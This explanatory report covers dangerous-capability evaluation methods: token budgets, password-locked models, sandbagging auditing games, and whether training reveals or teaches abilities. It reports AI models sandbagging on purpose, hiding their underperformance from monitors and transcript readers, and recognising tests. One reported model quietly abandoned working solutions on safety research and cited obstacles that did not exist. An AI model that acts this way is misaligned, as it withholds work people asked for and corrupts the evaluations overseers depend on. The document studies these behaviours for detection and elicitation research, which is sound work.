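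If a score depends on the token budget, a model has a curve of scores instead of a single one. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. Here are two invented models whose scores follow that pattern, with model A gaining 10 points for every tenfold increase in the budget and model B gaining 20:

| Budget per attempt (tokens) | Model A | Model B | Leader |
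|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% | 5% | A |
| 1 million | 30% | 25% | A |
| 10 million | 40% | 45% | B |
| 100 million | 50% | 65% | B |

The curves cross at about 3.2 million tokens, where both models score 35%. A scores higher with 1 million tokens and B scores higher with 10 million, so even if we accept success on these tasks as the right measure of danger, which model is more dangerous depends on the token budget.

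Changing the token budget changes the test protocol, not the measurement scale. If evaluators state the budget, their comparison is an ordinary ordinal claim. They can also make a claim about a range, such as "B scores higher at every budget from 10 to 100 million tokens". If one model scores higher at every budget an attacker could afford, evaluators can rank the two models without choosing a single budget.

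The ranking also depends on whether the budget is set in tokens or dollars. If A costs $1 per million tokens and B costs $5, then $10 buys 10 million tokens from A but only 2 million from B. At that budget, A scores 40% and B about 31%, although B leads when both get 10 million tokens. At these prices, B overtakes A only when the attacker can spend about $79 per attempt.

### Why a small budget can hide progress

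Suppose A is last year's model and B is its successor. In a test limited to 1 million tokens, B scores 5 points lower than A, which would suggest that the developer's newer model is less capable. At 100 million tokens, B scores 15 points higher than A.

Real models show a milder version of this pattern. On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months. The 14-hour figure may involve some extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI published its earlier estimates.

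A small budget has this effect partly because longer tasks need more tokens, so it cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first. Those are often the tasks that only the newest models could finish. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI kept to the smaller limit of 2.5 million tokens so that results would be comparable, and that without the limit the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. A fixed budget allows a fair comparison of what models can do with that budget, but the resulting trend measures the rate of progress only at that budget.

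A small token budget can also exaggerate progress. If a new model solves the same tasks as its predecessor with half the tokens, it will score higher on a small budget but the same on a large one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide range, which would reveal both kinds of error.

### Safety scores depend on the protocol too

Format and scaffold also affect the results of propensity tests. Gringras gave six models four safety benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). He tested each model directly and in three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers.

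In a smaller experiment, Gringras removed the answer options from the same questions. Measured safety rose by 4.8 points on the bias test and 19.6 points on the sycophancy test. Part of the change could come from the grading, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the free-form ones. He therefore treats the gaps as effects of measurement and doesn't claim that the models became safer.

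Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one point. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their replies, lowered it by 7.3 points. This scaffold usually dropped the answer options when splitting a question, so most copies saw a different question from the original. The average also combines opposite effects on individual models. On the sycophancy test, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6 and says that another team should repeat the work with a different model.

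These scores are meant to show how a model tends to behave, so a developer should test the scaffold and format that its users will get rather than search for the protocol with the best result. Gringras didn't test for dangerous propensities such as scheming, and it is unclear whether results for those propensities are equally sensitive.

### What reports leave out and what evaluators should do

Readers often can't tell which protocol produced a score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for the benchmarks in their study, including research papers, developers' documents and leaderboards. They found no token budget in 69% of them, no number of runs per task in 56% and no number of permitted submissions in 46%. Some of the evaluations may have had no token limit, but readers would need to know that too.

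Academic papers also omit such details. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can often turn this mode off. *Frontier Lag* found that only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models reported whether it was on. Of all the full texts it checked, 18.4% gave the test date. These papers mostly concern fields such as medicine and education, so the figures don't show how often developers leave these details out of dangerous-capability evaluations.

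AISI's checklist of good practice for elicitation experiments includes setting a baseline, choosing the type of analysis and running a small pilot study. Researchers should keep the tasks used to develop a method out of the final test, and fix obvious failures, such as a model misusing its tools, before drawing conclusions. They should also keep trying prompting techniques that might help, and record the ones that don't so that colleagues don't repeat the work. In its guidance for outside evaluators, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, also makes elicitation experiments part of running an evaluation.

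AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets and reports reach and reliability at each. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped growing as the budget increases. Reach that has levelled off is better evidence of a limit than reach that is still growing, but only for the scaffold and methods the evaluators used.

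## Tests on models whose abilities were hidden on purpose

When a model stops improving as evaluators add prompts, tools and tokens, it may have reached its limit, or the evaluators may have missed a method that would have worked. They can't tell which from the score alone. To check an elicitation method, they need a model whose true ability they already know, so researchers hide an ability in a model and measure how much of it each method recovers.

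Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks when the prompt contains a secret password and 10% when it doesn't. If an elicitation method raises the score to 50% without the password, it has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points, or 80%. In general,

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

### Making a password-locked model

The design comes from Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned a strong model on its own answers to questions that came with a password and on a weak model's answers to questions that didn't. One of the resulting models, with 7 billion parameters, wrote code at the level of a model that size when it saw the password and otherwise imitated the poor code of Pythia-1B, a much smaller model.

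The password represents any condition that evaluators might fail to discover. Results were similar when the trigger was the format of the question instead.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked four abilities in this way: writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions and explaining what is wrong with a piece of code. They then tried to recover each one by fine-tuning without the password, mainly by training the model to imitate correct solutions, called demonstrations.

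On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. Training on 512 demonstrations from one area usually unlocked the other areas about as well as training on demonstrations from every area, even when each area had its own password. On MMLU, the results varied by subject.

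The explanations of faulty code were an exception, improving quickly but never reaching the level the model showed with the password. This is probably because the strong model had learned this skill through a different kind of training, which worked better than imitating the reference explanations used as demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from the strong model itself, the model recovered nearly all of its hidden ability on every task.

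### When good demonstrations are missing

Evaluators may not have correct solutions to the tasks that worry them most, especially if a model is better at those tasks than any available expert. Greenblatt and colleagues gave the locked models demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes. The locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their own hidden level, however many demonstrations they received. This weakens the conclusions of some early safety tests, including Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

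Another option is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens the ones that a grader marks as correct. Evaluators need to recognise a good answer but don't have to write one. This recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and explain faults. It worked much less well on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing from a model locked to print random tokens.

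A later study by Ryd and colleagues gave the evaluators a less reliable grader. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, the team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers when a system prompt told it to. Other researchers then tried to restore its performance using weaker models. Fine-tuning on ten verified answers recovered 83% to 99% of the model's performance, but reinforcement learning alone almost always failed. When a weak model was the grader, the sandbagging model learned to write wrong answers that the grader accepted.

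Combining the two methods worked best. Fine-tuning on a weak model's answers got the sandbagging model to attempt the problems properly, and reinforcement learning could then reward its successes. The combination recovered 88% to 99%, even when the weak model was only Llama 3.1-8B. Fine-tuning alone on that model's answers had recovered just 40% in mathematics.

### Prompting, steering and stronger locks

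Fine-tuning requires access to the weights or to a training service, which outside evaluators often lack. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that need fewer resources. They used password-locked models and a new kind of locked model based on circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the internal activity behind unwanted outputs. The new lock was harder to undo than the password lock.

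On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, while steering their internal activity did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' ability. Combining techniques seemed to help. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning where possible, which is reasonable for code but may be less so for multiple-choice tests.

The same kinds of locked model appear in Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. That study tested them again and got these accuracies, where "base" and "instruct" are two versions of a Mistral model:

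| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the first words of the reply | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

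Prompting beat full fine-tuning by about 30 points on the password-locked models, although the recommendation would suggest the opposite. Fine-tuning may have had too few demonstrations, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. No method was best on all four models. An evaluator who relied on worked examples would have missed more than half of what the circuit-broken base model could do.

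The last row of the table shows the study's own method. Niyigaba and colleagues ran four models on the same questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They measured the activity of the models' attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. They then linked pairs of heads whose activity varied together and sorted the heads into groups. Every model had fewer links within groups when it sandbagged, whichever of four grouping methods the team used.

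Switching off the attention heads that had lost the most links raised the sandbagging models' scores more than switching off random heads did. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were not sandbagging. Training a small set of new parameters on those heads worked much better. Mistral-24B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 24% to 71%, compared with 68% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the results varied less from run to run.

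In this main experiment, the researchers could turn sandbagging on and off with a prompt, which an evaluator facing an unfamiliar model cannot do. The method doesn't depend entirely on that advantage, because the researchers managed without the password on the locked models. They don't claim to have shown that the lost links cause sandbagging.

### An auditing game with five models

The researchers in all of these experiments knew that the model was hiding something. An evaluator of a new model doesn't know whether it is hiding anything, and may wrongly conclude that it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with a contest between two teams. AISI ran the contest with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic.

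A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 points higher on at least one test with its password than without it. The red team could also give any model odd but harmless habits to mislead the blue team. In the first round, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine internal activity. In the second, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models.

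| Model | What it was | Blue team's credence in sandbagging, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | honest, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | sandbags only on capture-the-flag tasks, overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

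The blue team classified one model correctly in the first round and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. After the first round, the team said Cedar was the only model fit for deployment, but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. The team was right to suspect Oak, but partly for the wrong reason, since it was more confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test than on the capture-the-flag tasks. The team's confidence percentages are probably too extreme to be honest estimates, because winning required at least 90% confidence in each sandbagger.

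The blue team had done better in an easier practice game, where it caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest model. The red team had trained those sandbaggers on the output of models told to underperform, and one sandbagger sometimes made obviously deliberate errors. For the main game, the red team trained the sandbaggers to copy a weaker model, Llama 3.1-8B, so their mistakes were ones an honest model would make.

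### How each detection method did

Reading transcripts failed on Cedar, as neither the people nor the AI agents who read its answers found anything suspicious. They did find Yew suspicious, partly because it repeated commands that had already failed. Yew was a copy of the small honest model that the blue team had for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing but make it look larger. The team expected a model of that apparent size to do better. An AI agent also thought Baobab might have deliberately aimed for its score of 49.9% on a science test, because it was so close to half.

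Prompting misled the team more than anything else. The team tried worked examples and 16 system prompts. Some of these prompts, such as Bible verses, should not help an honest model, but several honest models improved with irrelevant prompts, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Prompting produced many false clues, though Oak's 8-point gain on the capture-the-flag tasks was a genuine one.

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did better. These were trained to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and they gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests. But they also reacted to double negatives, as the red team had hoped, which caused false alarms on Baobab and Oak. The blue team had no clean way to correct for this and gave the probes little weight.

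The most effective method was fine-tuning on correct solutions, as in the password-locking experiments. The team trained the models on one solution at a time, written by a Claude Opus model. It had no time to train Yew. Cedar's scores rose on every test where it had been sandbagging, to above the level it reached with its password, which was enough to identify it. Training on one test also raised Cedar's scores on others, but Oak hid only one skill, and training it on other tasks did not improve that skill.

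The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a capture-the-flag solution. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 points. Giving Oak its password raised the score by only 13 points, so the training recovered about 270% of the hidden performance. It evidently did more than undo the lock. The extra gain could reflect a skill Oak already had or one it learned, but either way the 35 points would have greatly overstated how much it was sandbagging.

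Training models not to refuse harmful requests had worked in earlier research, but here it didn't raise any sandbagging model's score, and most scores fell. After the game, the researchers also tried adding noise to the weights. This often improved performance on the tests where a model was sandbagging, but it often did the same when the model wasn't sandbagging, so an improvement would have been weak evidence of sandbagging.

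### False alarms

Training on a single demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it also improved honest models. Baobab, which was honest, gained 10 points on the science test, so the blue team kept suspecting it of sandbagging. The small comparison model, which the team knew to be honest, gained 10 points on part of a reasoning test. A large gain therefore shows that the first protocol underestimated the model's ability, but not that the model was sandbagging.

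False alarms matter more when sandbagging is rare. Suppose one model in 20 sandbags, and training raises the scores of 95% of sandbaggers and 20% of other models by 10 points or more. Among 400 models, 19 of the 20 sandbaggers and 76 of the 380 others would gain that much, so only one in five of the models with such a gain would be sandbagging.

When developers choose safeguards, it often doesn't matter whether a gain from fine-tuning reflects earlier sandbagging, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model could get the same gain. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on the evaluation task to remove any sandbagging, but not rely on the result to detect it. Detection still matters when a developer is deciding whether to trust the model with other work.

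Some gains are misleading even as measures of capability. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could win by copying the demonstrated moves. Evaluators can largely prevent this by testing on tasks that the demonstration doesn't solve.

### How far the results carry over

A method that fails to find a planted ability is clearly unreliable. Success is harder to interpret, because an ability that became hidden during ordinary training might be harder to recover than a planted one. Fine-tuning a finished model may hide its skills only superficially. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Models whose ability was hidden from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover it as models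 whose ability was hidden afterwards. They still recovered it with a small number of demonstrations, which is somewhat encouraging. Nobody knows whether the same multiple applies to a frontier model.

The artificial models also followed a fixed rule. A model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals might have to reason about when to do it, and evaluators could catch it if it wrote that reasoning down. It might also perform well whenever it detected that it was in training and underperform elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues consider both possibilities open, and acknowledge that ten models (counting the practice game) and one blue team are too few to estimate how often any method would work.

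The need for correct answers is a more practical limit. The tests in the auditing game had clear solutions, and a stronger model was available to write them. For an open-ended research task, or a weapons-related task that no expert has completed, evaluators may have neither a demonstration nor a reliable way to grade attempts. Evaluators could try reinforcement learning instead, but Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that researchers can build models that resist it, including on biosecurity tasks.

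### Sandbagging that nobody asked for

It is much clearer that deployed models can sandbag than that they do so without instructions. The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating material in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. They are therefore good evidence that Astra can sandbag, but weak evidence that it tends to.

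The best evidence of unprompted underperformance comes from safety research tasks, not from a dangerous-capability test. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of noticing that Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading checklist when the tasks were described as safety research and 16% when they were described as capabilities work. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

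Most of the gap remained after OpenAI removed open refusals and cases where Astra's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. The gap shrank substantially only when OpenAI removed every case where the reasoning contained even brief ethical doubt. In employees' ordinary use, Astra explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. The true rates could be higher, since the experiment found underperformance that didn't appear in the model's reasoning.

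An OpenAI researcher, Marcus Williams, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly. That explanation fits the results well, but it still raises a concern for capability testing. Tests of hacking or biological skill look at least as suspicious as safety research, so a model with the same habit could score too low on them without any plan to deceive. Evaluators who corrected only for open refusals would miss these low scores.

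Anthropic treats sandbagging as a possibility it can't rule out. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company's 2026 risk report says that models could lower their scores on dangerous-capability tests, either because people tell them to or on their own initiative. It adds that they may recognise tests more often than researchers believe.

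Anthropic had a model check 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability evaluations for sandbagging or refusals. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi describes the company's view that a model would be unlikely to sandbag repeatedly without ever mentioning it in its reasoning, and doubts that this will remain true. Cedar underperformed without leaving any sign in its transcripts, which supports that doubt. But Cedar was directly trained to do so, a much stronger cause than anything known to have acted on Claude.

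Independent testing hasn't settled the matter either. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, considered its own tests of limited use because the model so often identified them as tests. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of this evaluation awareness and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Its scores also fell slightly on some biology tests, and thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, wondered whether it was sandbagging. A small drop could equally come from noise, new refusals or a real loss of skill. Fine-tuning both models on a few correct solutions and comparing them again would help narrow down the cause, if someone can write the solutions.

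## Whether training reveals an ability or teaches it

Suppose a model solves no tasks in a hacking test, but solves 60% of a fresh set after fine-tuning on some worked solutions. The training may have brought out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one, and the two scores don't show which. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that the difference matters for safety. If the model already had the skill, someone with very little data and computing power may be able to bring it out. If the model lacked it, an attacker would have to supply more information, which is a higher and more predictable barrier.

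Researchers who lock a model's ability behind a password know that the ability is there, but with an ordinary model they have to infer this from how the training went. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) assumes that a model trained on a huge body of text probably has the capabilities that a later fine-tuning task needs. That seems reasonable for common skills but less so for dangerous ones, because the relevant material may be rare or absent in the training data.

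### How little training is enough

The simplest test is to count how many examples a model needs before it does a task well. Nobody could learn Finnish from one translated sentence, so if a model translates Finnish well after seeing one, it almost certainly knew the language already, and the example only showed it what to do. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all reasonable replies. One example shows the model which kind of reply the evaluators want.

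A low count of training examples can mislead if the task has an easy trick, as noughts and crosses did in AISI's auditing game. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples to recover multiple-choice skills that they knew were hidden in their models, so a high count doesn't show that the ability was missing.

Donoway and colleagues therefore count information instead of examples. During the first pass through the training set, the model predicts each answer before training on it. If it gives the right answer a probability of p, that answer costs log₂(1/p) bits, which is 2 bits at 25% and 0.15 bits at 90%. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), adds up how much more each answer cost than a new answer costs the finished model:

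EDL = (cost₁ − L) + (cost₂ − L) + … + (costₙ − L),

where L is the finished model's average cost on new questions of the same kind.

Suppose two models start by giving the right answers a probability of 25% and end by giving them 90%. The first improves all at once after five examples, while the second's loss per answer, measured in bits, falls in a straight line over a thousand. The excess description length (EDL) is about 9 bits for the first model and about 920 for the second. If the training labels are random, the EDL is about zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new questions.

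*Bits That Count* applied the measure to several families of models, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an existing ability, sometimes with a single example, took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In controlled experiments, the pattern depended on whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand, which is the best evidence that the test measures what it is supposed to.

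The number of bits depends on the training method as well as the model, so an evaluator with a clumsy method could get a high figure for a latent ability. Learning the answer format also adds bits, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answers themselves. For narrow skills, the figure can be misleadingly low. A rule that saves 2 bits per answer but applies to only 1% of the questions improves the average by 0.02 bits. Training could teach a model something new and dangerous about a rare kind of task, and the low figure on a broad test would make it look as if the model already knew it.

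How information accumulates during training may also indicate whether the training taught an ability or revealed it. Suppose a skill consists of 100 unrelated facts and each training example contains one of them at random. Covering all the facts takes about 519 examples on average. In a toy model of this kind, the information gained per example rises as the training set approaches full coverage. If the ability was already latent, most of the gain should come at the start. Learning a format also produces an early gain, so evaluators have to rule that out before treating an early gain as evidence of a latent ability.

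### How few parameters must change

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* restricts the number of parameters trained instead of the data. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

The argument is that a few numbers can't store a complicated skill. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about two or three sentences of text. But 10,000 parameters hold 20,000 bytes, enough for several pages of instructions, so the argument is much weaker for the 95% figure than for the 50% figure.

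The share recovered also rises along a smooth S-shaped curve, so someone has to choose the cutoff between revealing an ability and teaching it. Needing many parameters doesn't prove that an ability was absent, because the study's counts are upper bounds. A better choice of parameters might achieve the same result with fewer.

### Whether the ability carries over

If training a model on one set of tasks improves its performance on another, the model may already have had the second ability. The evidence is clearest when the tasks involve unrelated facts. Suppose developers train a model to stop giving the birthdays of 100 people, and someone then retrains it on 50 of them. If the model also gives the other 50 correctly again, it must have kept them, because the first 50 contain no information about them.

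Skills are harder to interpret because they overlap. A person who learns to add can then check a restaurant bill without being taught to. Carry-over therefore shows that two tasks have something in common, which could be a skill the model has just learned. A lack of carry-over doesn't prove that a skill was absent either, as Oak's hidden skill in the auditing game showed. The test is more useful for exposing false successes, such as a model that has learned to exploit a superficial cue in its training tasks and fails without it.

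Another approach avoids training the target model. Balasubramanian and colleagues also used their steering method to bring out step-by-step reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter model by transferring it from a 14-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's score on a mathematics test rose from 8.0% to 20.1%, slightly above the 18.2% that its instruction-tuned version scored when prompted to reason step by step.

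Success with steering suggests that the model already had most of the skill, but failure is weak evidence that it didn't, since evaluators may have used the wrong steering direction. To find the right one, they need a model or prompt that already produces the behaviour, and they would have neither for a dangerous skill that no model has yet shown.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Evaluators can also test whether the untrained model ever succeeds. This test is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method in which a program grades the model by checking its final answers.

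Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on a best-of-k score, typically when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

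The base model could solve nearly all the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition that the trained model could solve. In another experiment, the one-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the best-of-256 score fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training of this kind helps models find solutions they could already produce, and can reduce the range of problems they can solve.

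In the same study, training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning (distillation) raised its scores at every number of attempts tested, so the best-of-k test can detect new abilities when training adds them.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that best-of-k scores give credit for lucky guesses, since a model with a thousand attempts may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They counted an attempt as a success only if another model also judged its reasoning correct. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base version at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

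Guessing probably explains only part of the 2025 finding. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems their models could solve in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of 25 problems, the base model had produced at least one sound solution. Base models also overtook trained ones in coding, where passing a full set of tests by luck is almost impossible. Wen and colleagues relied on a fairly small model as the judge, although they checked its reliability by hand. Both teams worked with models of at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually make a model surpass its base model.

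Wen and colleagues also offer a theory of how rewarding only the answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 30% of the time, and a model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts. The model is then right 42% of the time overall. Attempts with sound reasoning succeed more often than that, so training tends to strengthen sound reasoning and weaken unsound reasoning. But the argument works only if the model reasons soundly some of the time before training. It explains how rare sound reasoning becomes common, and even people who think the training only reveals abilities can accept that.

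### Rare successes and impossible ones

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that reinforcement learning can create abilities by improving the steps that make them up. They treat a task as impossible for a model if the model fails all 128 attempts, which puts its success rate below about 2.3% with 95% confidence. They treat a task as feasible if the model succeeds at least one time in eight.

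The models trained only on single operations in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, including one based on an Enigma machine and one on knitting instructions. The test problems chained two to five operations. After training, 22.6% of the previously impossible problems became feasible, with an average success rate of about 60%. Some skills got worse, especially in the Llama and Gemma models.

The explanation is the same arithmetic that makes multi-step attacks seem to appear suddenly. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes all five 0.24% of the time. If training raises the rate per step to 70%, the model completes all five 17% of the time.

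This is good evidence that training on simple steps can make a practically useless skill useful. But 128 attempts are too few to distinguish an impossible task from one the model rarely completes. In the five-step example, the untrained model would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time, so evaluators would usually call the task impossible. With 1,000 attempts, it would succeed at least once 91% of the time.

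| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 128 attempts | In 1,000 attempts | In 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% (five steps at 30% each) | 27% | 91% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The 63% comes from 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, assuming independent attempts. Whether a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has the ability depends first on how often chance alone would succeed. Someone guessing a three-digit code also succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, without any real ability. By contrast, a program that picked 100 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have one chance in 10⁵⁰⁰ of producing a particular working exploit of that length. Specifying those 100 tokens from scratch takes about 1,660 bits of information, while picking one success out of 1,000 attempts takes about 10, so the model supplied most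 of the information.

It would still be odd to say such a model can reliably write the exploit, and on Harding and Sharadin's analysis it lacks the ability unless other conditions make it succeed more often. This may not matter to an attacker who can test the exploits automatically. At $10 per attempt, roughly the average cost of AISI's longer cyber runs, one success would cost that attacker about $10,000 on average. If fine-tuning raised the success rate to one in two, the cost would fall to $20, not counting the training. A state could afford either amount, but many criminals could afford only the lower one.

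*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes three things training can do: preserve rare correct answers, make fairly reliable ones more reliable, and discover new ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning mainly makes answers more reliable. Discovering new ones requires an addition such as distillation, search, tools or a curriculum that orders problems by difficulty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

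*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* also recommends reporting which problems the base model could solve but the trained model could not. This would be useful in dangerous-capability evaluations, because someone who stole the base model could get abilities that a test of the trained model would miss.

### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

If these tests work, they should give a different result when the ability is truly missing. Developers can try to remove knowledge from a finished model by training it not to use that knowledge, which is called unlearning. Or they can filter the relevant documents out of the data before training.

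Abilities that developers suppress after training tend to return quickly, as with the password-locked models that recovered after one demonstration. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that knowledge filtered out of the training data took far more retraining to restore. This contrast supports the idea that the amount of retraining needed is evidence of what the model already contained. It also suggests that a low score after unlearning is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone until somebody has tried to restore it.

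Filtering is better evidence, but it has limits too. Filters can miss documents, and a model might work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless material. An attacker who has the documents might also put them in the prompt, where a filtered model can still read them. Filtering can still show that the model doesn't supply the knowledge itself.

### A matter of cost, or a sharp line?

None of the tests identifies a point at which training stops revealing an ability and starts teaching it. Examples, bits, trained parameters and attempts are all matters of degree, and even knowledge that was filtered out can return with enough retraining. It may therefore be best to define "latent" by how much effort it takes to bring an ability out, as the working definition does, and to report that effort.

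There are still good reasons to distinguish more sharply between revealing an ability and teaching it. If a fact is in neither the weights nor the prompt, and the model can't work it out, it has to come from somewhere else. For example, no elicitation method will reveal a ten-digit number that someone chose at random after the model's training ended, except by a lucky guess. The same can be true of dangerous knowledge that depends on the result of an unpublished experiment.

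*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning gets no direct training signal from problems a model never solves, because it compares better attempts with worse ones and every attempt fails. Verified solutions can still help by revealing which reasoning steps the model lacks. In the paper's experiments, a simpler problem that used one of those steps could substantially improve the model's success on the hard problem. How rare success must be before the signal disappears depends on the number of attempts per problem. A model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts on average would have less than a 1% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but a 63% chance in 1,000.

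*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that training can have a real threshold in a simple mathematical model. If the base model is likely enough to choose the correct step at the start, training strengthens that choice. Otherwise, training can strengthen shortcuts that sometimes reach the right answer. The threshold separates abilities that training will improve from those it will suppress, but the base model may have some chance of success on either side.

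The strongest argument for separating latent abilities from absent ones is the gap that *Bits That Count* found between the training needed to bring out an ability and the training needed to teach one. Nobody has yet shown that dangerous abilities also fall into two groups, with training needs that differ by orders of magnitude and few cases in between. If they do, calling one group latent and the other absent would be useful, even though the amount of training needed varies continuously.

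Two abilities that cost the same amount of money to bring out can pose very different dangers, depending on what the training requires. If ten ordinary coding exercises are enough to bring out a hacking skill, a novice can do it. If it takes a thousand correct solutions that only specialists could write, an attacker needs the specialists first, and the model adds much less to what the group could already do.

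## What a low score shows about danger

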